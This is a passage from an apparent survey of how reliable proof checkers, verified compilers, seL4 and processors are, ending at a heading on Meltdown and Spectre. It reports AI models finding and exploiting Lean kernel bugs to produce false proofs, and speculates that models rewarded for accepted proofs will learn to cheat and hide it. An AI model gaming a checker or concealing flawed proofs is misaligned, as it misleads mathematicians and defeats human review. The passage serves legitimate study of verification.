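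VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with one of the Rocq bugs. The guard checker rejects recursive definitions that might never finish, because a proof that keeps referring back to itself could prove anything. It checked the calls a function makes to itself but missed calls between functions defined together. The bug was introduced in version 8.20, less than two years before Stérin's search.

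Lean's good record ended in July, when the release notes for version 4.32.1 (22 July 2026) described a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Users can extend Lean with their own programs, and a malicious one already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect *comparator*, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

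A more serious case began three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

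On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the bug arose because certain parts of a definition disappeared during processing before the kernel had checked them. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), issued the same day, the bug could also defeat comparator.

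*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists all versions of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected. The first stable version came out in September 2023, so the bug had been in stable releases for almost three years. It was therefore in the kernel when Stérin's search found nothing there, which shows that a clean search is weak evidence of soundness. Brossard quotes de Moura's reaction: "This is going to keep happening."

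It did. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), of 10 August, list three further soundness bugs and a possible fourth. One of the three could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to False, which he had found using the company's internal models:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had already found equal, but it combined these results in a way that made its answers depend on the order of earlier questions.
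- When the kernel could not settle whether an expression was a proposition, it skipped a safeguard instead of rejecting the expression.
- The software that runs the kernel counts how many references point to each object. This counter could overflow and corrupt memory on a machine with at least 18 GB free.

Fixes for all three bugs reached users on 21 August, according to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), and were also in the next regular release, on 14 September. Only a deliberately constructed input could trigger the bugs, according to the notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), so they matter more for proofs from untrusted sources than for a mathematician's own work.

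Lean's developers fixed eight definite soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August. Bugs were being found faster because more capable AI models were searching the kernel, not because it had suddenly become worse, and the bugs they found had been there for some time. The first two of Selsam's bugs were already in version 4.28.0, from early 2026, and nobody has published an earlier starting point for them, so they stayed hidden for at least about six months.

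Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault, this one outside the kernel. For one low-level text operation, Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results on extreme inputs. The security company found the fault while experimenting with GPT-5.6 and used the contradiction to construct a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch within five days.

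A reader could have detected this bogus proof by having Lean list the axioms it used. The list included an extra axiom, which Lean adds when a proof relies on compiled code. The user then has to trust the compiler as well, which makes the trusted computing base much larger. A bug was also found in the runtime of a verified zip program, which the program's proof did not cover.

### Where two checkers failed together

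A second checker should help, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. The bugs that Kumar and Selsam exposed provide a small test of this. Nanoda is the main external checker, and Mario Carneiro is writing another, lean4lean, in Lean so that he can prove it correct.

| Fault in the official kernel | In the kernel since | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of a definition (the Collatz case) | At least September 2023 | Did not have this bug, but an older version accepted the false proof because of another | Had the same bug |
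| Equality results that depended on order | Early 2026 or before | Rejected the false proofs | Current version rejects a test of this bug |
| Skipped safeguard for propositions | Early 2026 or before | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the bug |
| Overflowing counter | Unknown | Did not have the bug | Not reported |

Nanoda accepted a false proof in two of the four cases. In the Collatz case, the official kernel and nanoda had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both. A week before the Lean report, Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug and Bailey's project had fixed it, but the version that checked the disproof was a week old. According to de Moura, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

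If two checkers each missed one false proof in a hundred and failed independently, only one in 10,000 would get past both. That calculation works for accidental errors, but not when someone can run both checkers and keep adjusting a proof until it passes. Copied code also reduces the protection from a second checker. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had ported that part of the official kernel.

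A public test site for Lean checkers includes false proofs based on the first two of Selsam's bugs. Twelve checkers, including the current official kernel, reject the false proof in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, but two small checkers, rpylean and nyaya, accept it. Those two reject the related proof in Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts both proofs. Most of the other checkers would therefore have warned a user of that version, but rpylean and nyaya would have missed the first false proof.

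Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, has a similar record. The register lists it as unaffected by 27 of the 56 bugs, mostly because it leaves out the fast evaluators where many of them occurred. It also helped to find one of the bugs in 2014, when Enrico Tassi ran it on the Mathematical Components library and discovered that Rocq had not been saving some of the constraints on type levels. Two bugs that were still open in the register affect the command that lists a proof's assumptions. VulnCheck issued an advisory on one of them in August 2026, and coqchk rejects the file in that case too.

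*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) announced that Lean 4.35.0 would include four additional checkers, including nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche. Con-leche comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which is somewhat circular, but a bug in that kernel would make the proof worthless only if it affected this particular proof.

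Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and the software that runs the compiled program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. This translation is the fourth checker, con-ron. For a compiler bug to make both checkers accept an invalid proof, it would have to occur in both languages. Running several checkers also takes little time. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. So when someone finds a soundness bug, users can recheck old proofs far more easily than referees could reread old papers.

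### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A kernel without bugs can still give false assurance. If someone translates a claim wrongly into formal language (*misformalisation*), the computer checks a valid proof of a different statement. Running more checkers doesn't catch this error, because each of them correctly accepts the proof.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean version required that the sum of the primes minus the even number be zero. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the requirement for every even number from 6 up. All six kernels in Lean's online version of comparator accepted the proof. Karazoupis tested 999,998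 even numbers, starting with 6, and the pair gave the right sum only for 6.

No one who had tested the number 20 would have announced a proof of Goldbach's conjecture on this basis. A similar slip could be much harder to notice in a long chain of definitions. Comparator reduces this risk by checking the theorem in the submitted code against a statement the user trusts, but a person still has to write or read that statement carefully.

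A formal proof can also establish the stated theorem by a different argument from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating a written proof may change the argument to produce code that Lean accepts, so its success does not show that the original text was correct. The Lean proof can still be sound, so this finding is consistent with *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), which includes a Navier–Stokes result of this kind among formalised theorems.

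Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. That rules out a fully reliable automatic translator, but it doesn't stop an expert from checking one short statement. Buzzard's count of OpenAI papers whose Lean code did not state the main theorem suggests that such mismatches are far more common than exploited soundness bugs. On his blog, Xena, Buzzard recommends a few tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code. As of November 2026, nobody had run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

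### Have soundness bugs spoilt real work?

Paulson has long thought that users' worry about soundness bugs is misplaced. "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs," he wrote in January 2012, in reply to Schmalz. He had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. But in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, his comment on the Collatz case, he noted that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that a monstrous new one might turn up tomorrow.

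For honest work, the evidence from 2026 supports him. Con-leche accepts all of Mathlib, so Mathlib's theorems don't depend on the bugs in the official kernel. The false proofs that year came from people and AI models that set out to exploit a bug, or at least ended up exploiting one. An ordinary mathematical mistake is very unlikely to produce the odd combination of definitions that Selsam's bugs required.

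Adams had objected in 2012 that this might not last. He expected that if formal proof became a business, companies would outsource it to contractors, some of whom would be tempted to exploit soundness bugs deliberately. AI models are now a stronger reason for concern than contractors were, because a developer who trains a model by rewarding it for each proof that Lean accepts also rewards it for finding and exploiting bugs in Lean. Security teams have started to treat soundness bugs as security vulnerabilities. In August 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026) recorded the fault in the guard checker as a vulnerability of medium severity.

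In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256, for charity, on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof could fool experts. One of them, Max, wins if, within a year, someone publishes such a proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a soundness bug or a subtle misformalisation. Max expects models to learn to cheat during training and to become good at hiding it.

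Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts would notice in time. To escape them, a false proof has to look normal in every tool they might use, and the Collatz disproof did not. Its faulty definition, written out as ordinary Lean code, produces an error before it reaches the kernel. Gopinathan diagnosed the disproof three days after it was published, although Max says anyone who reviewed it could tell that it was a cheat. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit in a very large proof. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has 13 million lines, far more than two programmers could read in 48 hours.

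## What has gone wrong in verified compilers and operating-system kernels?

A sound proof checker guarantees that a proof is valid, but a verified program can still misbehave on a real machine if the assumptions behind its proof are wrong. The verified C compiler CompCert and the verified operating-system kernel seL4, which runs in some electric cars and drones, have been in use long enough to show how such assumptions can fail.

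### What the two proofs cover

Compilers rearrange and simplify programs to make them faster, and a mistake in one of these steps can change what a program does. CompCert's developers proved in Rocq that its steps preserve the program's behaviour. If CompCert compiles a program that does nothing the C standard leaves undefined (such as reading past the end of an array), the resulting assembly code, the readable form of processor instructions, behaves as the source code specifies.

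CompCert's proof begins after partly unverified code has read the source text, and it ends before unverified code expands the last instructions and prints them. It relies on Rocq, on the compiler that builds CompCert, on the assembler and linker, and on formal models of C and of each processor. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined how each of these could still lead to wrong code. One assumption, that a program's requests for memory always succeed, is false, but they know of no step in CompCert that exploits it.

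seL4 has about 10,000 lines of verified C code. Its proof, in Isabelle, shows that this code does what its specification says and nothing more. Klein (2009) listed what the original proof assumed to be correct: the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the hardware and the management of caches, which are small fast memories that hold copies of data from main memory. The boot code alone was about 1,200 lines, by the count of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

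The compiler is no longer on that list in some configurations, because a separate tool proves that the finished binary matches the C code. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, adds in *seL4* (2026) that the verification covers only kernels running on a single processor core. He decided against compiling the kernel with CompCert. The two projects use different logics, and nobody has shown that they assume the same meaning for every C program, so joining the proofs would leave a gap between them.

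### Random programs against eleven compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and with three or more compilers, the one that disagreed with the rest was probably at fault. This works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard.

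"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 new bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source C compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, has also had bugs. Version 1.6 got the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` wrong. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the compiled program treated it as false. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end. Two more came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out one instruction's 16-bit limit on a number, so CompCert sometimes put in a larger one. The assembler rejected the result, so no wrong program came out. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover the conversions between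 number types that had caused some of the bugs.

Yang and colleagues then used about six years of processor time to test CompCert. By early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence for the part of CompCert that its proof covers, which is the middle of the compiler, where optimisation happens. Csmith was designed to test that part, and it found many bugs there in GCC and LLVM. The result is much weaker evidence for floating-point numbers, strings and several other features that Csmith's programs did not use.

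### CompCert since 2011

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the faults found in later versions and two offshoots of CompCert. None was in the proved parts. Two were in the front end, and one of these gave an array three bytes instead of four when a local variable had the same name as a global one. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints the assembly code. For example, CompCert printed the inputs of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order, and a routine for copying memory could silently go wrong on four families of processors. The faults arose because the code was tedious, with many cases, and nobody had systematically tested all of them.

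Some errors had not yet done any harm. For several built-in operations, CompCert's model left out some of the registers (a processor's own storage slots) that the operation overwrites. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in those registers. If a developer had later added and properly proved a certain common optimisation on two of the affected processor families, CompCert would have started to produce wrong code, and every proof would still have passed.

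Errors in CompCert's front end were still being fixed in February 2026. *CompCert 3.17*, the release notes from AbsInt, which sells the compiler, lists errors in the handling of switch statements and in arithmetic done during compilation. A month later, according to CompCert's news page, the compiler qualified for use with a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a sensible way to use such a compiler, in which the engineers avoid every CompCert extension that lacks a proof. The paper also puts CompCert's bug rate orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. The gap was smaller in early Csmith tests, which found 11 bugs in CompCert and 79 in GCC, though GCC is a far larger program and the 11 include crashes.

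### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can survive losing one. The rules by which the servers agree are notoriously hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, guessed what might be missing, and tested their guesses with a tool that duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and caused spurious system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked for it in the others.

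Of the 16 bugs found, 11 were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk.

| Source of the error | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer: messages | 5 | Code assumed that a request arrives in one piece, or that the network never loses or repeats a message; a client could smuggle in extra commands; a library left part of a failed message in its buffer |
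| Shim layer: disk | 3 | Code assumed that log entries are always complete, deleted the old backup before saving the new one, or took a backup it could not open for one that did not exist |
| Shim layer: limits | 3 | A buffer was too small, a message too large for the network, or the memory for nested function calls ran out |
| Specification | 2 | One did not forbid carrying out a request twice; one test compared a value with itself in effect, so it always passed |
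| Proof tools | 3 | Two tools reported success after the prover had crashed or a user had interrupted it; one package included incompatible libraries |

Two of the tool bugs together meant that any program would have passed IronFleet's checks, even one that asserted a falsehood. The incompatible libraries made the prover crash, and the build program then reported that the code had passed.

The gap in IronFleet's specification was harder to see. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that doesn't recognise the repeat may, for instance, add to a counter twice. IronFleet handled repeated requests correctly, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness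 left repeated requests to the application. The proof still gave no guarantee to a customer who assumed that the specification covered them.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in more than eight months of work, which included a specific search for them. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. The team warns against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But the protocol was the hardest part of the verified systems, and the proofs seem to have worked there. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs.

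### Seven faults in seL4

According to seL4's page on its proofs, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, but small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations. The table lists the security-relevant faults in seL4's release notes for versions 13.0.0 (2024), 14.0.0 (2025) and 16.0.0 (2026).

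| Fault | Fixed | Present since | Relation to the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash when running virtual machines on several Arm cores | July 2024 | Version 12.0.0 | Unverified configuration |
| Crash in a cache operation on 64-bit Arm | July 2024 | Version 5.0.0 | Unverified configuration |
| Cleared memory still readable by a route that bypasses the cache, Arm | July 2024 | Version 4.0.0 | Unverified area |
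| Crash from wrong records of virtual processors, x86 | November 2025 | Version 4.0.0 | Unverified configuration |
| Malicious code in a virtual machine and its manager could take over the kernel, 64-bit x86 | July 2026 | Version 13.0.0 | Unverified configuration |
| Crash in a cache operation on 32-bit Arm | July 2026 | All earlier versions | Assumption of the proof |
| Register contents passed from one thread to another, Arm | July 2026 | All earlier 32-bit versions; 9.0.0 on 64-bit | Assumption of the proof |

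The two faults in the last rows also affect verified configurations. In the 32-bit Arm case, a program with enough privileges could request a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use. The kernel carried it out without checking for this, and the whole system crashed. The proof did not rule out this crash because it relied on the assumption that cache operations are harmless. In March 2026, Heiser wrote that the verification rules out kernel crashes, subject to the proof's assumptions. Four months later, one of those assumptions, which Klein had stated openly in 2009, turned out to be false.

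At least two of the seven faults were present in the first release of the feature they affected. One is a crash that dates from version 5.0.0, which seL4's list of releases gives as the first to support 64-bit Arm. Another let an attacker take over the kernel through 64-bit virtual machines, which version 13.0.0 introduced. Engineers also find faults in new features while they are still working on the proofs. For example, two engineers working on a security proof for 64-bit Arm independently discovered that the kernel could undo changes to a virtual machine's timer.

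Heiser gives one example of obsolescence. The team had calculated the longest time any kernel operation could take on older Arm processors, but they could not update the calculation for newer chips because Arm stopped publishing the necessary instruction timings. They recently repeated the calculation for an open-source processor design.

### A specification that leaves out a failure

A small example shows how a program can meet its specification and still fail. Suppose a program shortens text made only of letters, by writing each run of equal letters as a number and a letter. It turns "aaaabbb" into "4a3b". A second program expands the result again. The specification is

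*expand*(*shrink*(*x*)) = *x* for every text *x*.

The proof is short. For each run of *n* equal letters, *shrink* writes *n* and the letter, and *expand* reads them and writes the letter *n* times, so every run comes back as it was.

Suppose someone sends *expand* the 13 characters "999999999999a". The program tries to write almost a trillion letters, which would take about a terabyte of memory, and crashes. This doesn't contradict the proof. The specification covers only what *expand* does with the output of *shrink*, and *shrink* would produce these characters only from a text of almost a trillion letters. The specification also doesn't mention the size of the computer's memory or require *shrink*'s output to be shorter than its input, and "abc" becomes "1a1b1c".

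The remedy is to also require *expand* to report an error instead of writing more than, say, a billion letters. The original specification is then false for longer texts, so it needs a condition on the length of *x*. Someone has to think of the hostile file before making these changes.

### The lean-zip case

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and expands files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under one gigabyte, expanding the compressed version returns the original.

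In April 2026 a programmer tried to break lean-zip and described the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He used the AI model Claude to test the program, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 test programs in parallel for about 19 hours. They fed lean-zip 105,823,818 inputs, many deliberately damaged, while other tools checked for memory errors. Claude also wrote 48 files itself, modelled on known attacks on similar software.

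The tests found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two faults outside the proof:

- Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run, could set aside too little memory. To store *n* bytes it asks for 24 + *n*. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, like a car's odometer passing its maximum. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a space of 23 bytes.
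- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files believed whatever size a file claimed for its contents. A file of 156 bytes that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the claim first.

The archive reader had no theorems, so its fault is the one in the worked example. The runtime fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and therefore any Lean program that lets an outsider choose such a size.

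The clean result for lean-zip's own code is less informative than one might expect from 105 million tests. The tools checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, whether or not the program has been proved correct. The tools were not designed to check what the theorem proves, which is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data.

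### Where errors survive

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports a division of the trusted computing base into formal models of components, components without a model, and the tools that check the proof. The table counts the faults above in these three groups, with specifications and assumptions included among the models. It leaves out CompCert's crashes and its later faults, for which there is no complete count.

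| Evidence | Specification, model or assumption | Unproved code | Proof tools | Proved property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith on CompCert | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 2 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| seL4 release notes | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| lean-zip tests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 24 | 3 | 0 |

Unproved code accounts for 24 of the 33 faults. Most of the shim-layer bugs could also be counted in the first column, because the code broke an assumption that the proof had made about it. The zeros in the last column are more reliable, because Csmith testing and Fonseca's team both deliberately targeted the proved parts. Still, all these counts come from six programs, three of which were research prototypes.

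There is even less evidence about how long these faults stayed hidden. Only two have usable start and end dates. The seL4 fault that allowed a kernel takeover lasted 2.1 years, from the release of version 13.0.0 to the fix. The fault in Lean's runtime had been in stable releases for about 2.6 years when Claude found it. The 32-bit Arm crash is probably over ten years old, given how long seL4 has been in use, but its notes list the affected versions only as "all previous versions". Fonseca and colleagues do not report when the 16 bugs they found were introduced. CompCert's history is public and Monniaux and Boulmé identify many fixes by commit, so someone could date those bugs as Qu dated the ones in Linux.

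These few intervals cannot support a general average, since all but one come from a single kernel. Nobody has found an error in the proved parts, so they have no hiding time to measure. Users of a verified product could take the Linux figures as a rough guide for its drivers, parsers and start-up code, which engineers wrote and tested in the ordinary way. Errors there may stay hidden longer than those figures suggest, because far fewer people run seL4 or CompCert than Linux, which gives a rare fault fewer chances to appear.

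## How long do design faults in processors go unnoticed?

The proofs of CompCert and seL4 assume that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes. Almost every modern processor deviates from its manual somewhere, and manufacturers publish lists of the deviations they know about. These lists cover far more faults than the records of verified software do, but they contain less information than the Linux kernel's history about when each fault arose and when someone found it.

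### How a fault becomes an erratum

Engineers describe a new processor in a language much like a programming language and check that description before anyone makes a chip. They simulate the processor running test programs, many of them random, and formally verify some parts. Simulation is slow, and according to *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on speeding it up, commercial pressure limits it to a few weeks or months. The first real chips run tests at full speed, but engineers can see little of what happens inside them. *Phoenix*, a 2006 study of processor faults, puts all this checking at 50 to 70% of development time.

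An *erratum* is a design fault that the maker publishes after the chip goes on sale. A full entry gives the trigger, the context, the effect and, if there is one, a workaround. In one fault of IBM's 750FX, the trigger is a request for data that is missing from the small first-level cache while the processor is emptying the larger second-level cache. The context is that power management is on, and the effect is that some data in the larger cache may become corrupt. Workarounds often switch off the feature involved, which can slow the computer.

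A design fault is in every chip of a model. Factories also produce some individual chips with defects, and Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) cite a rate of about one in 1,000 in large data centres. An engineer can expose a defective chip by comparing it with a good one of the same model, but that doesn't work for a design fault because both chips have it. Only design faults are relevant here, since they are errors in something that people checked and accepted.

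### What the lists contain

In *RemembERR*, Solt, Jattke and Razavi (2022) collected the errata that Intel had published for the first twelve generations of its Core processors and AMD for its processors since 2008. Merging duplicates within and across documents reduced the 2,563 entries to 1,128 distinct errata, 743 from Intel (out of 2,057 entries) and 385 from AMD (out of 506). Two of the researchers then classified every erratum separately and settled their disagreements over seven rounds.

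According to the *RemembERR* project page, 49% of the errata need at least two different kinds of trigger. The most frequent triggers are changes to configuration registers and to the processor's power state. The need for combinations of triggers helps explain how the faults got through testing. With 100 conditions to vary, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, and each combination may also depend on timing.

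Some faults survived through 11 generations of Intel Core processors, or more than a decade, but they weren't necessarily hidden for that long. A maker that knows of a minor fault may keep the old circuit in its next chip because changing it could introduce a worse one. Intel's lists of faults would look much the same if it had instead found a fault late and added it to the documents for every generation at once.

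Sarangi and colleagues had found that a fault very rarely persists from one generation to the next. They compared Intel's chips from the Pentium to the Pentium 4, a period in which Intel redesigned the core twice. Many generations of the later Core chips were revisions of the one before, which probably explains much of the difference. A long-lived design gives an old fault more time to spread, as Baker's method of proof did in mathematics.

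Intel suggested no workaround for 35.9% of its errata and AMD none for 28.1%, about a third overall. A maker can still correct such a fault in a later version of the chip, but customers usually live with it for as long as they use the earlier version. Makers also choose not to fix some faults. *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* (Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues, 2007) found that 17% of the Pentium 4's errata occurred only in Intel's contrived tests and that Intel did not plan to fix them.

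### Do the discoveries level off?

The ten processors in the Phoenix study had between 18 and 103 published design faults each, with a mean of 51. The study gives one total per processor and no dates for the entries, so it can't show whether disclosures slow down as a chip ages. Two counts for the Athlon 64 family, which went on sale in 2003, suggest that its list was still growing in the second year or later. Documents up to June 2004 listed 48 faults, and AMD's 2005 list had 63. Part of the increase may come from the Opteron, a related server chip that the 2005 list also covered.

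The evidence that fault discovery levels off is better for the period before release. Sarangi and colleagues, citing Intel's work on the first Pentium M, report that the rate at which testers find new faults drops almost to zero in the last ten weeks. Yet they count 33 design faults for the Pentium M by December 2004, 21 months after its launch. Intel may have known about some of them at launch. The others probably emerged later because Intel's engineers had already found most of what their tests could find, and other tests or customers' machines then produced different conditions.

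A processor's maker may know about a design fault before it is published, so the publication date is only the latest date by which the maker could have learned of it. For example, researchers disclosed details of one attack on processors in June 2024, but Intel had found the problem independently and released a fix in March, according to Slashdot's *Spectre Flaws Still Haunt Intel, AMD as Researchers Found Fresh Attack Method*. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* states that the company's own researchers found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it dealt with in 2024. Intel has an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, a record based on outside researchers' disclosures would leave out most of the discoveries.

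The lists also lose entries. Luu's *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* points to a disclaimer that Intel may remove an erratum once it no longer sells the affected version. Anyone who collects the lists years later can therefore miss the removed errata, which is a form of left truncation. Intel's twelfth Core generation had been on sale for less than a year when Solt and colleagues published their data, so its list was certainly still incomplete.

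### Three cases with dates

The times in this table start when the first affected chips went on sale, because chipmakers do not publish when their engineers made each mistake.

| Fault | First affected chips | Found | Made public | Time until found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division | 1993 | May or June 1994 | November 1994 | About 1 year |
| Meltdown and Spectre | 1995 | 2017 | January 2018 | About 22 years |
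| Branch Privilege Injection | 2018 | By September 2024 | May 2025 | About 6 years |

### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel's Pentium divided faster than earlier chips because it worked out two binary digits of the quotient at a time. At each step it chose a digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a negative digit could correct an earlier one that was too high. In decimal, for example, one could divide 87 by 3 by starting with 3 tens instead of 2. That leaves 87 − 90 = −3, so the next digit is −1, and the answer is 30 − 1 = 29. The Pentium looked up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder.

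This method corrects small misjudgements but not large ones. Each digit counts for a quarter as much as the one before, so all the later digits together can add at most

2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

of a unit. In five places the table contained 0 where it should have contained 2. At those places the part of the quotient still to be found was close to 8/3 of a unit. Choosing 0 left all of it for the later digits, which could supply only a quarter of that amount.

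Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* published a test in December 1994 that anyone could run in a spreadsheet. The test divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplies the result by 3,145,727. The answer should be the original number, but a Pentium returned 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. The correct quotient is about 1.33382, and the chip had calculated 1.33374. The divisor is 3 × 2<sup>20</sup> − 1. Factors of two only move the binary point, so the division circuit treats this as a number just below 3. The divisors that could trigger the error were those slightly below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27.

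The choice of test cases mattered much more than their number. About one in nine billion divisions of randomly chosen numbers gave a wrong result, so a test of a billion random divisions would have had only an 11% chance of hitting the fault. The engineer Tim Coe estimated that one in 200,000 divisions failed when the divisor was very close to 3, so a million tests there would almost certainly have exposed it.

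Intel blamed a script that had left five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from microscope images of the chip and finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. All 16 lie along a boundary that Intel's engineers had put slightly too low, which suggests a mathematical mistake rather than a copying error. The Intel designer Robert Colwell gave another explanation, probably wrong, in which engineers relied on a faulty proof to shrink the table and the testers trusted the proof. He said the original table came from the earlier 486 chip, but that chip had no such table.

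Intel found the fault in its own tests in May 1994, according to one account, or in June, according to Gwennap. On 13 June the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed a wrong value in a calculation about prime numbers. According to Dr. Dobb's, he searched his 3,000-line program for the cause and for a while blamed a bug he had found in his compiler. By October he had traced the error to the processor. The trade press reported it in November, about five months after Intel had found it.

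Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped four to five million faulty chips. Intel assumed that a spreadsheet user performs 1,000 independent divisions a day, and so would get one wrong result in 27,000 years. If every faulty chip had been used that way, one of them would still have given a wrong result about every two days. Nicely seems to have been the only person to notice a wrong result in ordinary work, because the chip gave no warning. Intel's 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the processors.

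### Proofs for arithmetic circuits

Arithmetic suits formal verification well because an international standard has defined the correct result of each basic floating-point operation since 1985, and testing can cover only a tiny share of the roughly 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible pairs of 64-bit numbers. In the years after the Pentium recall, AMD obtained a machine-checked proof for the division routine of its K5 processor. By 2009 Intel was relying mainly on formal verification, in place of much of its usual testing, for the units that carry out calculations in its Core i7.

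The public evidence on whether the proofs worked is indirect. The pipeline core, which executes instructions, accounted for 7 of the 63 faults in AMD's 2005 list and 18 of the Pentium 4's 109. Most of the others involved memory, power management, debugging aids and other functions around the core. This pattern is consistent with the proofs working, but Sarangi and colleagues attribute it to more thorough testing of the core and to the reuse of its parts across projects.

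Faults still turn up in operations closely related to arithmetic. On the Athlon 64, an instruction called AAM, which adjusts the result of a decimal multiplication, could give a wrong answer if another AAM followed within three instructions. Intel's twelfth-generation Core chips can, in rare conditions, save the wrong address for the data that the floating-point unit last used. A proof that the division method is correct would not rule out either fault, because the first depends on the timing of neighbouring instructions and the second is an error in record-keeping.

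### Meltdown and Spectre

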